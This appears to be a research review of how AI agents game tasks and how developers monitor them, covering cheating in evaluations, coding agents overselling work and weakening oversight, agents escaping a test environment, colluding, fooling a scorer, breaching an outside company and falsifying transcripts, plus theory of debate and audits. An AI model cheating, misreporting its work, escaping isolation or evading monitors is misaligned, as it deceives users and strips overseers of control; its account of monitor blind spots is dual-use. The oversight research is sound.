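When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Models that did mention the action often said it was permitted, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. A developer who asks only whether a model broke any rules may therefore miss cheating that the model would have described if asked what it did.

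Reading the chain of thought was not enough either, because models often cheated without reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4.7 decides for each action how much reasoning to write, and it rarely wrote any for the action AISI classed as cheating. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

The agent in OpenAI's 2025 experiments usually wrote down its plan, which made written reasoning look more dependable than it did in AISI's tests. Some models in AISI's tests also considered in writing whether a step would be cheating, then took it anyway. A monitor can catch those cases from the reasoning, but it also needs to see the actions to catch cases where the reasoning doesn't reveal the cheating.

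### How missed cheating distorts a capability estimate

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on detecting cheating. METR (2026) wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

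METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. The standard method also assumes that METR caught all the cheating. Any cheat it missed would count as a success and inflate the estimate. Counting detected cheats as failures could make the estimate too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding those attempts avoids counting them as failures but leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for the estimate.

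METR nevertheless found the overt misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring of internal use had detected incidents in which the model cheated or concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI had shared them. METR argues that such monitoring would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR partly credits OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought, although OpenAI had disclosed a month earlier that graders had accidentally seen some models' reasoning.

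This argument is weak where it moves from overt cheating to tendencies that a model might take more care to hide, because a monitor that is good at detecting overt cheating can still be poor at detecting those tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents already gave some grounds for this concern, since they included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

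A fall in detected misbehaviour is therefore hard to interpret, as a low flag rate was in the earlier training example. METR says an outside evaluator cannot settle this in an ordinary pre-release test, because it would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. For this evaluation, METR relied partly on incidents OpenAI shared and on OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. OpenAI also had to approve the text. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

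### Gaming in ordinary coding sessions

In August 2026, Transluce, an AI research organisation, looked for misbehaviour in about 8,600 real coding sessions. The sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own staff.

The study covers two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it leads the user to believe that its work is more complete or better checked than the evidence supports. It evades monitoring when it weakens testing, review or other oversight without permission. Overselling is close to specification gaming because the agent gets the user's approval without doing what the user wanted.

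In one session, the agent was supposed to ask a user sixteen questions about a planned product, but the tool for asking them was broken and returned only empty answers. The agent invented an answer to each question, recorded the answers as the user's decisions and saved them for other agents to follow. The user then asked why nobody had asked them anything. Transluce classed this case as severe. In another session, an agent listed a menu link on a page it could not open as "verified working". Transluce did not class that case as severe, because the user could check the link at a glance.

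Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using detailed written rubrics. The rubric for overselling required it to collect the agent's claims and compare them with the relevant commands and results in the transcript. To develop the rubrics, the researchers ran them on 100 random sessions, checked severe flags by hand and compared the judge's verdicts with hand labels on a small set of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every severe flag and decided whether to overturn it. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

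The table gives the rates of severe cases that Transluce found.

| Sessions | Monitor evasion | Overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The results for Transluce's own sessions suggest that false alarms don't account for most of the flags, though at rates this low they easily could. If the judge wrongly flagged 1.9% of ordinary sessions for severe monitor evasion, it would have flagged about 70 of those 3,671 sessions, but it flagged at most one. This is good evidence unless something about the SWE-chat sessions made honest work look worse.

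Missed misbehaviour is a larger source of uncertainty. The second model examined only sessions that the judge had flagged as severe, so it could remove false alarms but could not find what the judge had missed. The true rates may well be higher. The two datasets also differ too much for either to give a general rate for coding agents. The results cannot be used to rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

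### Why rates from tests may not hold in use

How often a model cheats depends partly on the setting. METR notes that the wording of a task and the software around the model can both affect the rate. According to CyberScoop, when OpenAI tested unreleased models, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold if it used the software and instructions from the public version of ChatGPT.

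Models may also recognise a test and behave differently, sometimes for the worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, reports that the models that often reasoned about the test itself obeyed warnings less often in tests than in comparable real use. The tests still had some value for comparing models, because models that did better on them also tended to do better in real use.

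Monitoring real work avoids some of this artificiality, but the resulting cases can be ambiguous. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too. This weakened oversight, but it seems to have resulted from a misunderstanding.

OpenAI gives other reasons for caution about its internal data. Its monitors may miss misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and researchers at an AI company use the models differently from most people. Safeguards that block an action also prevent OpenAI from seeing what the model would have done next.

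### OpenAI's layered monitoring

In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitored its internal coding agents. On 29 October, it described a much broader system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). This system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Less capable models get partial coverage.

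The system has four layers. Each is more expensive than the one before, so it examines fewer cases.

| Layer | What it examines | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | The model's internal activations | Flagged activity goes to the reviewer, with a random 5% of the rest |
| Reviewer, a language model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases go to an investigator |
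| Investigator, an agent that can run code | The agent's wider history and the purpose of the task | Some cases go to a fuller investigation, and others straight to a person |
| Automated investigation, for sensitive work | Network logs, system records and earlier incidents | The system decides whether to alert a person |

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that someone may need to stop, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

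The random 5% sample is one of the few published attempts to look for problems that a monitor missed. Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology news site, reports that OpenAI included the sample because the company is still finding out whether probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

Suppose the probes leave a million pieces of activity unflagged and 400 of them involve misconduct. A sample of one in 20 will contain about 20 of the 400. If the reviewer recognises 15, OpenAI can multiply by 20 and estimate that the probes missed 300. The estimate leaves out the other 100 because the reviewer would not recognise them either, so the sample only measures how much of the misconduct the reviewer can detect is missed by the probes.

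Sampling is also a weak defence against a single brief event, which has only a 5% chance of being selected. A long incident is much more likely to be sampled. If it produced 45 pieces of activity and OpenAI sampled each one independently, the chance that at least one reached the reviewer would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%.

OpenAI sends frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex sessions straight to the reviewer, without first filtering them through the probes. The 5% sample therefore gives no information about misses in this traffic. OpenAI has to learn what the reviewer misses in other ways, and it lists audits of current traffic among its checks.

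High-priority alerts that reach a person usually get to the security and training teams in less than 15 minutes. But Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for most work. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at night. Other traffic triggers pages only in working hours, except for internal Codex traffic, which triggers none. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

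When a monitor flags a run during training, OpenAI also leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the run in the training data. Unlike the filtering and penalising in the earlier training experiments, this gives the model no direct incentive to hide misconduct. Some indirect pressure remains because OpenAI uses trends in the flags to help decide whether to continue, change or pause training.

For customers, the system can pause a conversation and show the user what it found. It does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff, and it covers only some kinds of request. Privacy commitments can also limit how much context the monitor receives. OpenAI will therefore probably learn less about what the monitor misses when customers use its models than when its own staff do.

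### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that required them to exploit a specified weakness in software and retrieve a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to communicate, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

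The agents had found a simple way to produce the correct flags within hours. They did not rely on it because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check, so the simple cheat would have worked. The agents kept cheating even though they expected the check, and they put a great deal of effort into getting around it.

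OpenAI had warnings before July. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw agents reaching the open internet in late May. That team had also seen an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June a cybersecurity tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using such a board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

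People and ordinary security tools noticed part of the activity, but nobody stopped it. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in the evaluations where the incident began. As Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the breach is not a case of reasoning monitors running and failing. It is still evidence about monitoring in practice, because a monitor can fail to prevent harm when nobody turns it on or nobody acts on its alert.

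The training rewards may also have contributed. The Next Web reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A monitor that only raised alarms during the test would not have corrected those rewards.

Working out what had happened was difficult even afterwards. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some activity was missing from the records, and the agents under investigation had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. METR saw only small-scale falsification but, as Henry notes, could not rule out better attempts that it had missed. It also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own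 researchers.

### What a replay can show

OpenAI later ran its expanded monitors on the recorded behaviour from the incident. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI's view that the alert would have given staff "time to interrupt the activity" before the agents reached outside services.

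OpenAI had made similar claims in August, in its technical report on the incident. It argued that guardrails it already used in its products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, and said that its reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. All these results come from the same incident, so they support one another less than results from separate incidents would.

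The replay shows that the records contained enough evidence for an automated system to raise an alarm in time. In terms of Xu's bound, the transcripts of this incident were distinguishable from ordinary work. But the replay is much weaker evidence of the monitor's reliability than a prospective test, in which OpenAI would finalize the monitor first and then test it on incidents its designers had not seen.

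One problem is that the designers knew what they were looking for. OpenAI uses recorded incidents to evaluate its monitors, so it could have adjusted the instructions or thresholds until the monitors caught this one. Even without deliberate adjustment, people who have just studied a breach tend to build a system that detects its main features. Replaying a known exploit would not reveal a gap like the one in Kezendirane's monitor, which missed the exploit that its instructions did not name.

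Judging this result also requires a measure of false alarms, such as how many alerts the same settings produce during an ordinary week, because a monitor that flagged everything would have raised an alert within 30 minutes too. OpenAI's account gives no detection rates.

The replay also cannot test how staff would have responded to a later alert. Staff received an alert on 27 June and decided to let the evaluation continue. They might have treated an alert in July as more urgent, or responded the same way. The recorded agents also could not react to the new monitor. Live agents that knew about it might have behaved differently, especially since the original agents put so much effort into dealing with a check that did not exist.

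A single incident is weak evidence about recall. A monitor that catches half of all such incidents would pass a test with one incident half the time. To show with 95% confidence that recall was above 90%, OpenAI's monitor would need to catch 29 out of 29 independent incidents, because a monitor with 90% recall would do that only 4.7% of the time. The incidents would also have to resemble the future ones that OpenAI worries about.

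A detection in September is better evidence because the monitors were running during live training. A model found a way to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The Tribune reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. Both the monitors and the response worked this time. However, this was another escape to the internet, which OpenAI had particular reason to look for by then, and the case is on record because the monitors caught it.

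Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July, before the expansion. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed, and that agents could avoid or delay review in several ways. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. The testers did not evaluate the later changes, and OpenAI could redact information it considered confidential.

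OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents can change a task, watch the response and try again. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then see whether its safeguards detect the behaviour. If it published the share of cases detected and the false alarm rate on ordinary work, the result would be much closer to a prospective test than the replay is.

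### Models' growing control over their reasoning

A reviewer that reads the chain of thought is most useful when a model cannot easily choose what its reasoning reveals. OpenAI calls a model's ability to shape its written reasoning on request "controllability". Controllability scores were close to zero for the models OpenAI measured in early 2026, but rose to 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

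Controllability differs from monitorability, which the tests built by Guan and colleagues measure directly. A model that can leave something out of its reasoning when told to may still write candidly during ordinary work. The rise therefore does not prove that Astra hides gaming, but it weakens the argument that the reasoning can be trusted because models could not hide much in it even if training encouraged it.

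The change also affects how much weight to give older results. When Baker and colleagues found that reading an agent's reasoning greatly improved detection, the agent probably had little ability to control that reasoning. If a model has much more control, a monitor with the same measured recall may be less dependable, because its recall depends more on the model not using that control to hide information. Anwar and colleagues expected the ability to hide information to remain a small problem for now, but these scores are a reason to revisit that expectation.

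A monitor can lack information even when the model it monitors is not trying to hide anything. Claude Opus 4.7 often wrote no reasoning before the actions that AISI classed as cheating. Access to a model's reasoning does not always help. As a monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra missed more violations when it read both the reasoning and the actions than when it read only the actions.

For GPT-6.2, OpenAI's December account lists tests of whether the model circumvents restrictions, misleads users, takes improper actions, follows unauthorised requests from other agents or violates its required behaviour. It gives no new controllability or monitorability score. To find out whether models are using their greater control over their reasoning, OpenAI could take incidents found in network logs or other outside records and report, for each release, the share in which the agent's reasoning gave any sign of the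 incident. A fall in that share would be a warning even if the reasoning monitor raised fewer alarms.

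## The regress argument and the theoretical replies to it

OpenAI has a language model look for misconduct that its activation probes missed, but the resulting estimate leaves out anything the language model cannot recognise. A third system could check the language model, but then someone would have to check the third system. In this regress of oversight, each automated overseer makes mistakes and so seems to need another. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) describes a related "dependency trap", in which people most want help from AI where expert judgement is unreliable or scarce, but need that judgement to tell whether the help is any good.

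The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A proxy has errors that training can exploit, so a developer needs a monitor.
2. An automated monitor approximates the same human judgement as the proxy, so it has errors of its own.
3. People cannot check the monitor themselves, because there is too much work to read or the work is too hard to judge.
4. Another automated monitor therefore has to check the first, and the same reasoning applies to that one, without end.

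Skalse and colleagues' theorem and most of the training experiments support premise 1, so the replies deny one of the other two.

| Reply | Premise it denies | Assumption that carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking is easier than doing | 3: people can judge work that they could not do | Judging takes less skill than producing |
| Recursive reward modelling and amplification | 3: people can judge hard work in parts | The parts are simple and leave nothing out |
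| Debate | 3: people can judge a dispute about hard work | Refuting a lie is easier than telling one |
| Formal proof and real-world outcomes | 2: neither one approximates human judgement | The specification is right, or the harm is visible |
| Random human audits | 3: people can check a sample | The auditor is right |

Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that no monitor can establish its own reliability. A long chain of monitors could still work well enough, depending on how often the monitors in it fail.

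### How quickly a chain weakens

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyses chains in which each trusted system oversees a stronger one. A chain works only if every level does, so the paper multiplies the levels' probabilities of success. If each level works with probability 0.95, for example, a chain of five levels works with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, and a chain of ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%.

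Multiplying assumes that the levels fail independently. The table shows how much this matters if each level still holds 95% of the time.

| Levels | Independent failures | Levels always fail together | No two levels ever fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 75% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% | 50% |

Assuming that the levels fail independently underestimates the chain's reliability if they tend to fail together. Ten monitors built from one model might all be sound or all have the same flaw, and the chain would then be about as reliable as a single monitor.

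The effect reverses when several monitors check the same run and any one of them can raise the alarm. Assuming that their errors are independent is then too optimistic, because correlated errors make it more likely that all of them miss the same gaming.

The bigger danger for a chain is probably that 0.95 is too high for the upper levels. A developer may have measured it at the bottom, where people can check the answers, while higher levels oversee more capable systems. If the probability falls by five points at each level, from 95% to 75%, a five-level chain holds only 44% of the time. Engels and colleagues also warn that dependencies between the steps could make errors compound or die out.

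### Checking can be easier than doing

A chain can be short if a fairly weak overseer can judge much stronger work. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, make this one of their two main assumptions: for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. (The other is that a model can learn what users want accurately enough.)

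They support it with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly by following it. Most computer scientists believe many problems have this gap between finding and checking, though nobody has proved it.

The assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer of "yes" can take as much work as answering the question. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to judge than to produce. An explanation helps only if it is honest or the user can see its faults.

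In the route example, a proposed route is quick to check, but nobody knows a comparably quick way to check a claim that no route exists. Confirming that a flagged command is a hack is like checking a proposed route, but confirming that a run contains no hack requires ruling out every kind of hack. So even if checking is easier than doing, that is a better reason to expect high precision from a monitor than high recall.

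Leike and colleagues also recognise that an agent can learn to exploit a frozen reward model, as one did in an Atari game. They call this kind of gaming possibly the greatest weakness of their approach, and propose to keep collecting human feedback during training so that people can correct the reward model.

### Splitting the judgement into parts

Some work is too hard for people to judge unaided, such as machine code or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. For these tasks, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling:

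1. People judge an agent's work on a task they can evaluate. A reward model learns from their judgements, and the agent trains on its score.
2. That agent helps people judge a second agent's work on a harder task, for example by summarising it or checking details. Their judgements train the second agent's reward model.
3. The second agent helps people judge a third, and so on.

One of their examples is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. People would take too long to read and assess whole novels, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the helpers in the same way.

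The scheme requires that each helper's task be simpler than the task it helps to judge, and that the list of things to check be complete. If nobody assesses some aspect of the novel, training can push that aspect in any direction. A checklist covering accuracy, tone and helpfulness would not have included how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and another look for omissions, which would catch some gaps but not those that both agents miss.

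People also do a smaller share of the judging at each successive level, so the judgments depend more on the helpers. Leike and colleagues compare the argument for the whole hierarchy to a proof by induction. If the first level and each step after it were sound, every later level would be sound too. But they leave open whether small mistakes grow or shrink from one level to the next.

Whether each level can repair faults in the one before it could matter more than the number of levels. Suppose a level built on a sound one is sound 95% of the time, and a level built on a faulty one repairs the fault half the time. As the chain grows, the chance that the latest level is sound settles at about 91%. If no level repairs faults, that chance falls towards zero.

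Iterated amplification is a closely related method. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions, giving these to copies of a model, and combining the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. This gives a slightly better model, which answers the subquestions in the next round.

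Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. Copies of the model could estimate costs, look for risks and work out which groups of passengers each design serves badly. Each question can be split further, and the person decides how to weigh the answers. No outside score defines a good design, so the model learns what people value only from how the person splits the question and combines the answers.

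The assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of the model can give better answers than one copy alone. The improvement can be small and the process very inefficient, because the model needs only a slightly better answer to learn from. Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations often outperform individuals. In their experiments, though, a hand-written program split the questions, so the results do not show whether people can split real questions well.

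Splitting a question into smaller ones creates many chances for error. If each question is split into three, five rounds of splitting produce 243 questions. With 99.9% accuracy on each, all 243 answers are right only 78% of the time. An estimate of a transit system's cost can still be useful if one figure is slightly wrong, but a single false step invalidates a mathematical proof.

To save the person's time, Christiano and colleagues train another model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, which then generates the training data. The scheme is therefore based on an approximation of human judgement, so premise 2 applies again.

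### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) begins with a version of the regress. An answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, so a second system points it out. That criticism may also have flaws, and so may any criticism of it. The paper proposes that two AI systems continue this exchange until they reach a point that a person can judge.

Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most useful true things. Each system is trained only to win. If one recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali, the first might object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second might reply that an express service takes two weeks. The person now has to judge a claim about passports instead of comparing every possible holiday.

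The theory replaces the person with a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The problems such a program can solve alone form the class P. If an AI system proposes an answer and the program only checks it, the pair can solve problems in NP, such as finding the round trip. Irving and colleagues prove that a debate with polynomially many turns and perfect play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

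Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are among the first 2²⁰ numbers, which is just over a million:

1. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half, which together fix the count for the upper half.
2. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and Bob says which.
3. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue.
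4. After 20 rounds, one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

If Alice lied about the total, Bob can always trace the lie to a single number. If she told the truth and keeps doing so, he cannot win. The judge does some simple arithmetic and one primality test instead of a million.

Irving and colleagues stress that these results are only analogies. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. For real debates, they rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and say that only experiments can show where this holds. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) add that the two systems need equal abilities and proper incentives to oppose each other.

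Human time also limits debate. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict people's verdicts and using it to judge most debates. They argue that this model can be weaker than the debaters, and developers can compare its verdicts with people's on the same debates. This model is still a reward model, and the debaters would be training against it.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, Bob wins because he knows the true counts and can see where Alice lied. If he didn't know them, he might be unable to refute her. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how debaters on the wrong side could build long, complicated arguments that their honest opponents could not rebut simply and concisely.

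*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor.

Bob knows that Alice is wrong, but the rules require him to pick the range where her claim fails, and he would have to find a factor to do that. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. Debate needs lying to be harder than refuting a lie, but here Alice lied with almost no effort and refuting her is practically impossible.

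If one of ten claims is false at each of five stages, Bob will guess the false one at all five in only about one of 100,000 debates. A model trained on the results would learn that this kind of lie nearly always wins. The same thing could happen with a large program that both debaters know is faulty but neither can debug.

One solution is to stop splitting the argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater can always win with a polynomial amount of computation, even if the opponent uses exponentially more. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece works.

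### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol keeps the splitting but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, says whether a claim is true, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims that should settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
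4. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice earns a reward if she correctly predicts whether Bob's estimates for the subclaims will imply a higher or lower probability than the one he gave before. If she predicts the wrong direction, she loses. Bob's payoff is always the opposite of hers. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces Bob's new estimates.

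Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can be certain that the argument as a whole fails and still give each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing, and hiding the flaw no longer gives her an advantage.

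Bob could abuse this freedom by assigning low probabilities to the subclaims of a good argument. To rule this out, the theorem requires the argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of asking whether most published studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Here ρ is 4, so a 0.1% chance of error in each study adds at most 0.4 percentage points to the risk that the conclusion is wrong. In a proof with 300 necessary steps, ρ is 300, and the same chance of error in each step could add 30 percentage points.

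With d levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees two things:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however Bob plays.
- For any strategy Alice might use, honest or not, some estimator can hold her average payoff to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. This estimator needs only a limited amount of computation beyond hers, and stability is not required.

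If ρ is 2 and d is 5, an honest prover earns at least 1/64, or about 0.016. A prover that answers about 60% of questions correctly earns at most about 0.009, plus a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. Training that finds the best strategy for Alice should therefore favour correct answers. In the formal version, she answers more than 95% of questions correctly, but only if her ability to answer the subclaims and the stability of her arguments each fail on at most one question in 6,400.

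An unstable argument loses even if it is correct, which makes the protocol less useful but keeps it safe. Alice needs only one stable argument for each true answer.

Many questions about specification gaming look unstable. In Li and colleagues' transcripts, a typical hack was one command among 264, so the answer about a single command can reverse the verdict that a run is clean. Repeatedly halving the transcript gives ρ = 2 at each of about eight levels, so training would need on the order of 2⁸ = 256 debates to get a useful signal. That is about one debate per command, so the protocol saves little work unless Alice finds a better way to argue that the run is clean.

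The guarantee has other limits. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers, so real training would have to find the estimator some other way. The bound on Bob's computation also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split, although a trained model might need much less computation. The guarantee holds on average over questions, so it can fail on a particular one. It also assumes the person judges the smallest claims correctly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the researchers found and corrected the mistake.

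Chen and colleagues reach a similar condition without a second debater. They consider tasks such as checking a long legal contract, where every passage needs a human judgement. In their protocols, one AI system proves that its conclusion follows from those judgements, and a person checks a few of them. If the conclusion would stay the same with 1% of the judgements wrong, their most efficient protocol needs on the order of 100 checks, however long the contract is. No protocol of this kind can work for every task, because somebody has to check every judgement when the conclusion depends on all of them being right.

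### Stopping at an outside check

A chain of monitors can end in a formal proof instead of another monitor, because a program such as Lean can verify each step without approximating anyone's judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims, which tend to be unstable, and debate for less precise ones. A proof ends the regress for the question of whether a program meets its written specification. But a program can provably satisfy a specification that leaves out something people want, and the specification is then one more proxy.

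Real-world outcomes can also serve as a check. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use them to decide how much weight an agent's overseers should get. Several weaker overseers score each action the agent might take and compare it with a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The more their scores differ from the default's, the larger the penalty on that action. A caution level, λ, multiplies the penalty and changes after each step:

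new λ = old λ + η(loss − α)

Here the loss is 1 if the action causes harm and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm the developer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 5% and η = 1, each harmful outcome raises λ by 0.95 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05. The caution level therefore holds steady when one action in 20 causes harm. If harm is more frequent, caution rises until the agent falls back on the default.

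Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target, even if circumstances change or an adversary chooses them. The guarantee holds even with unreliable overseers, because the rule corrects for their mistakes afterward. However, it requires that somebody observe the losses and that the default be safe. If people notice only half of the harmful outcomes, a 5% rate of observed harm means a true rate of about 10%, and an agent that conceals its failures makes the rule less cautious. Outcomes can also arrive too late. Christiano and colleagues note that collecting data on a transit system's outcomes could take ten years.

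Random human audits work sooner. The developer randomly samples runs that the monitors did not flag, and people examine each one closely. This measures what the whole system misses, however many levels it has and however their errors depend on one another.

Suppose people audit 300 unflagged runs and find no gaming. If the share of gamed runs among all unflagged runs is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when p is 1%. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean audits, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean audits.

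A limit of 1% can still allow many misses. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs, the monitor left 93,300 unflagged, and 200 of those were gamed. A random audit of 300 unflagged runs would find none of the 200 about half the time. The developer could then conclude only that the monitor had missed fewer than about 930 gamed runs. Since it had caught 1,800, its recall could be as low as 66%, although the true figure was 90%. If even one failure in 100,000 cases is too many, random audits alone would need about 300,000 clean results.

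The limit also applies only to runs like those in the sample. If a developer audits one model and then trains it further against the same monitor, the old audits provide little evidence about the new model.

This assumes the auditor is right. If auditors recognise only half of the gamed runs they examine, 300 clean audits put the missed share below about 2% instead of 1%. If they never recognise a particular exploit, no number of audits can put an upper limit on how common it is. People are not always good at this kind of checking. Participants in one of Recchia and colleagues' studies became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

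A developer can estimate the auditors' miss rate by mixing known gamed runs into the sample without telling them. If the auditors catch 80% of these runs, the limit from 300 clean audits rises to about 1.25%. Like any labelled test, this can't measure how often they miss kinds of gaming that nobody has recognised yet.

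## Experiments on recursive and scalable oversight

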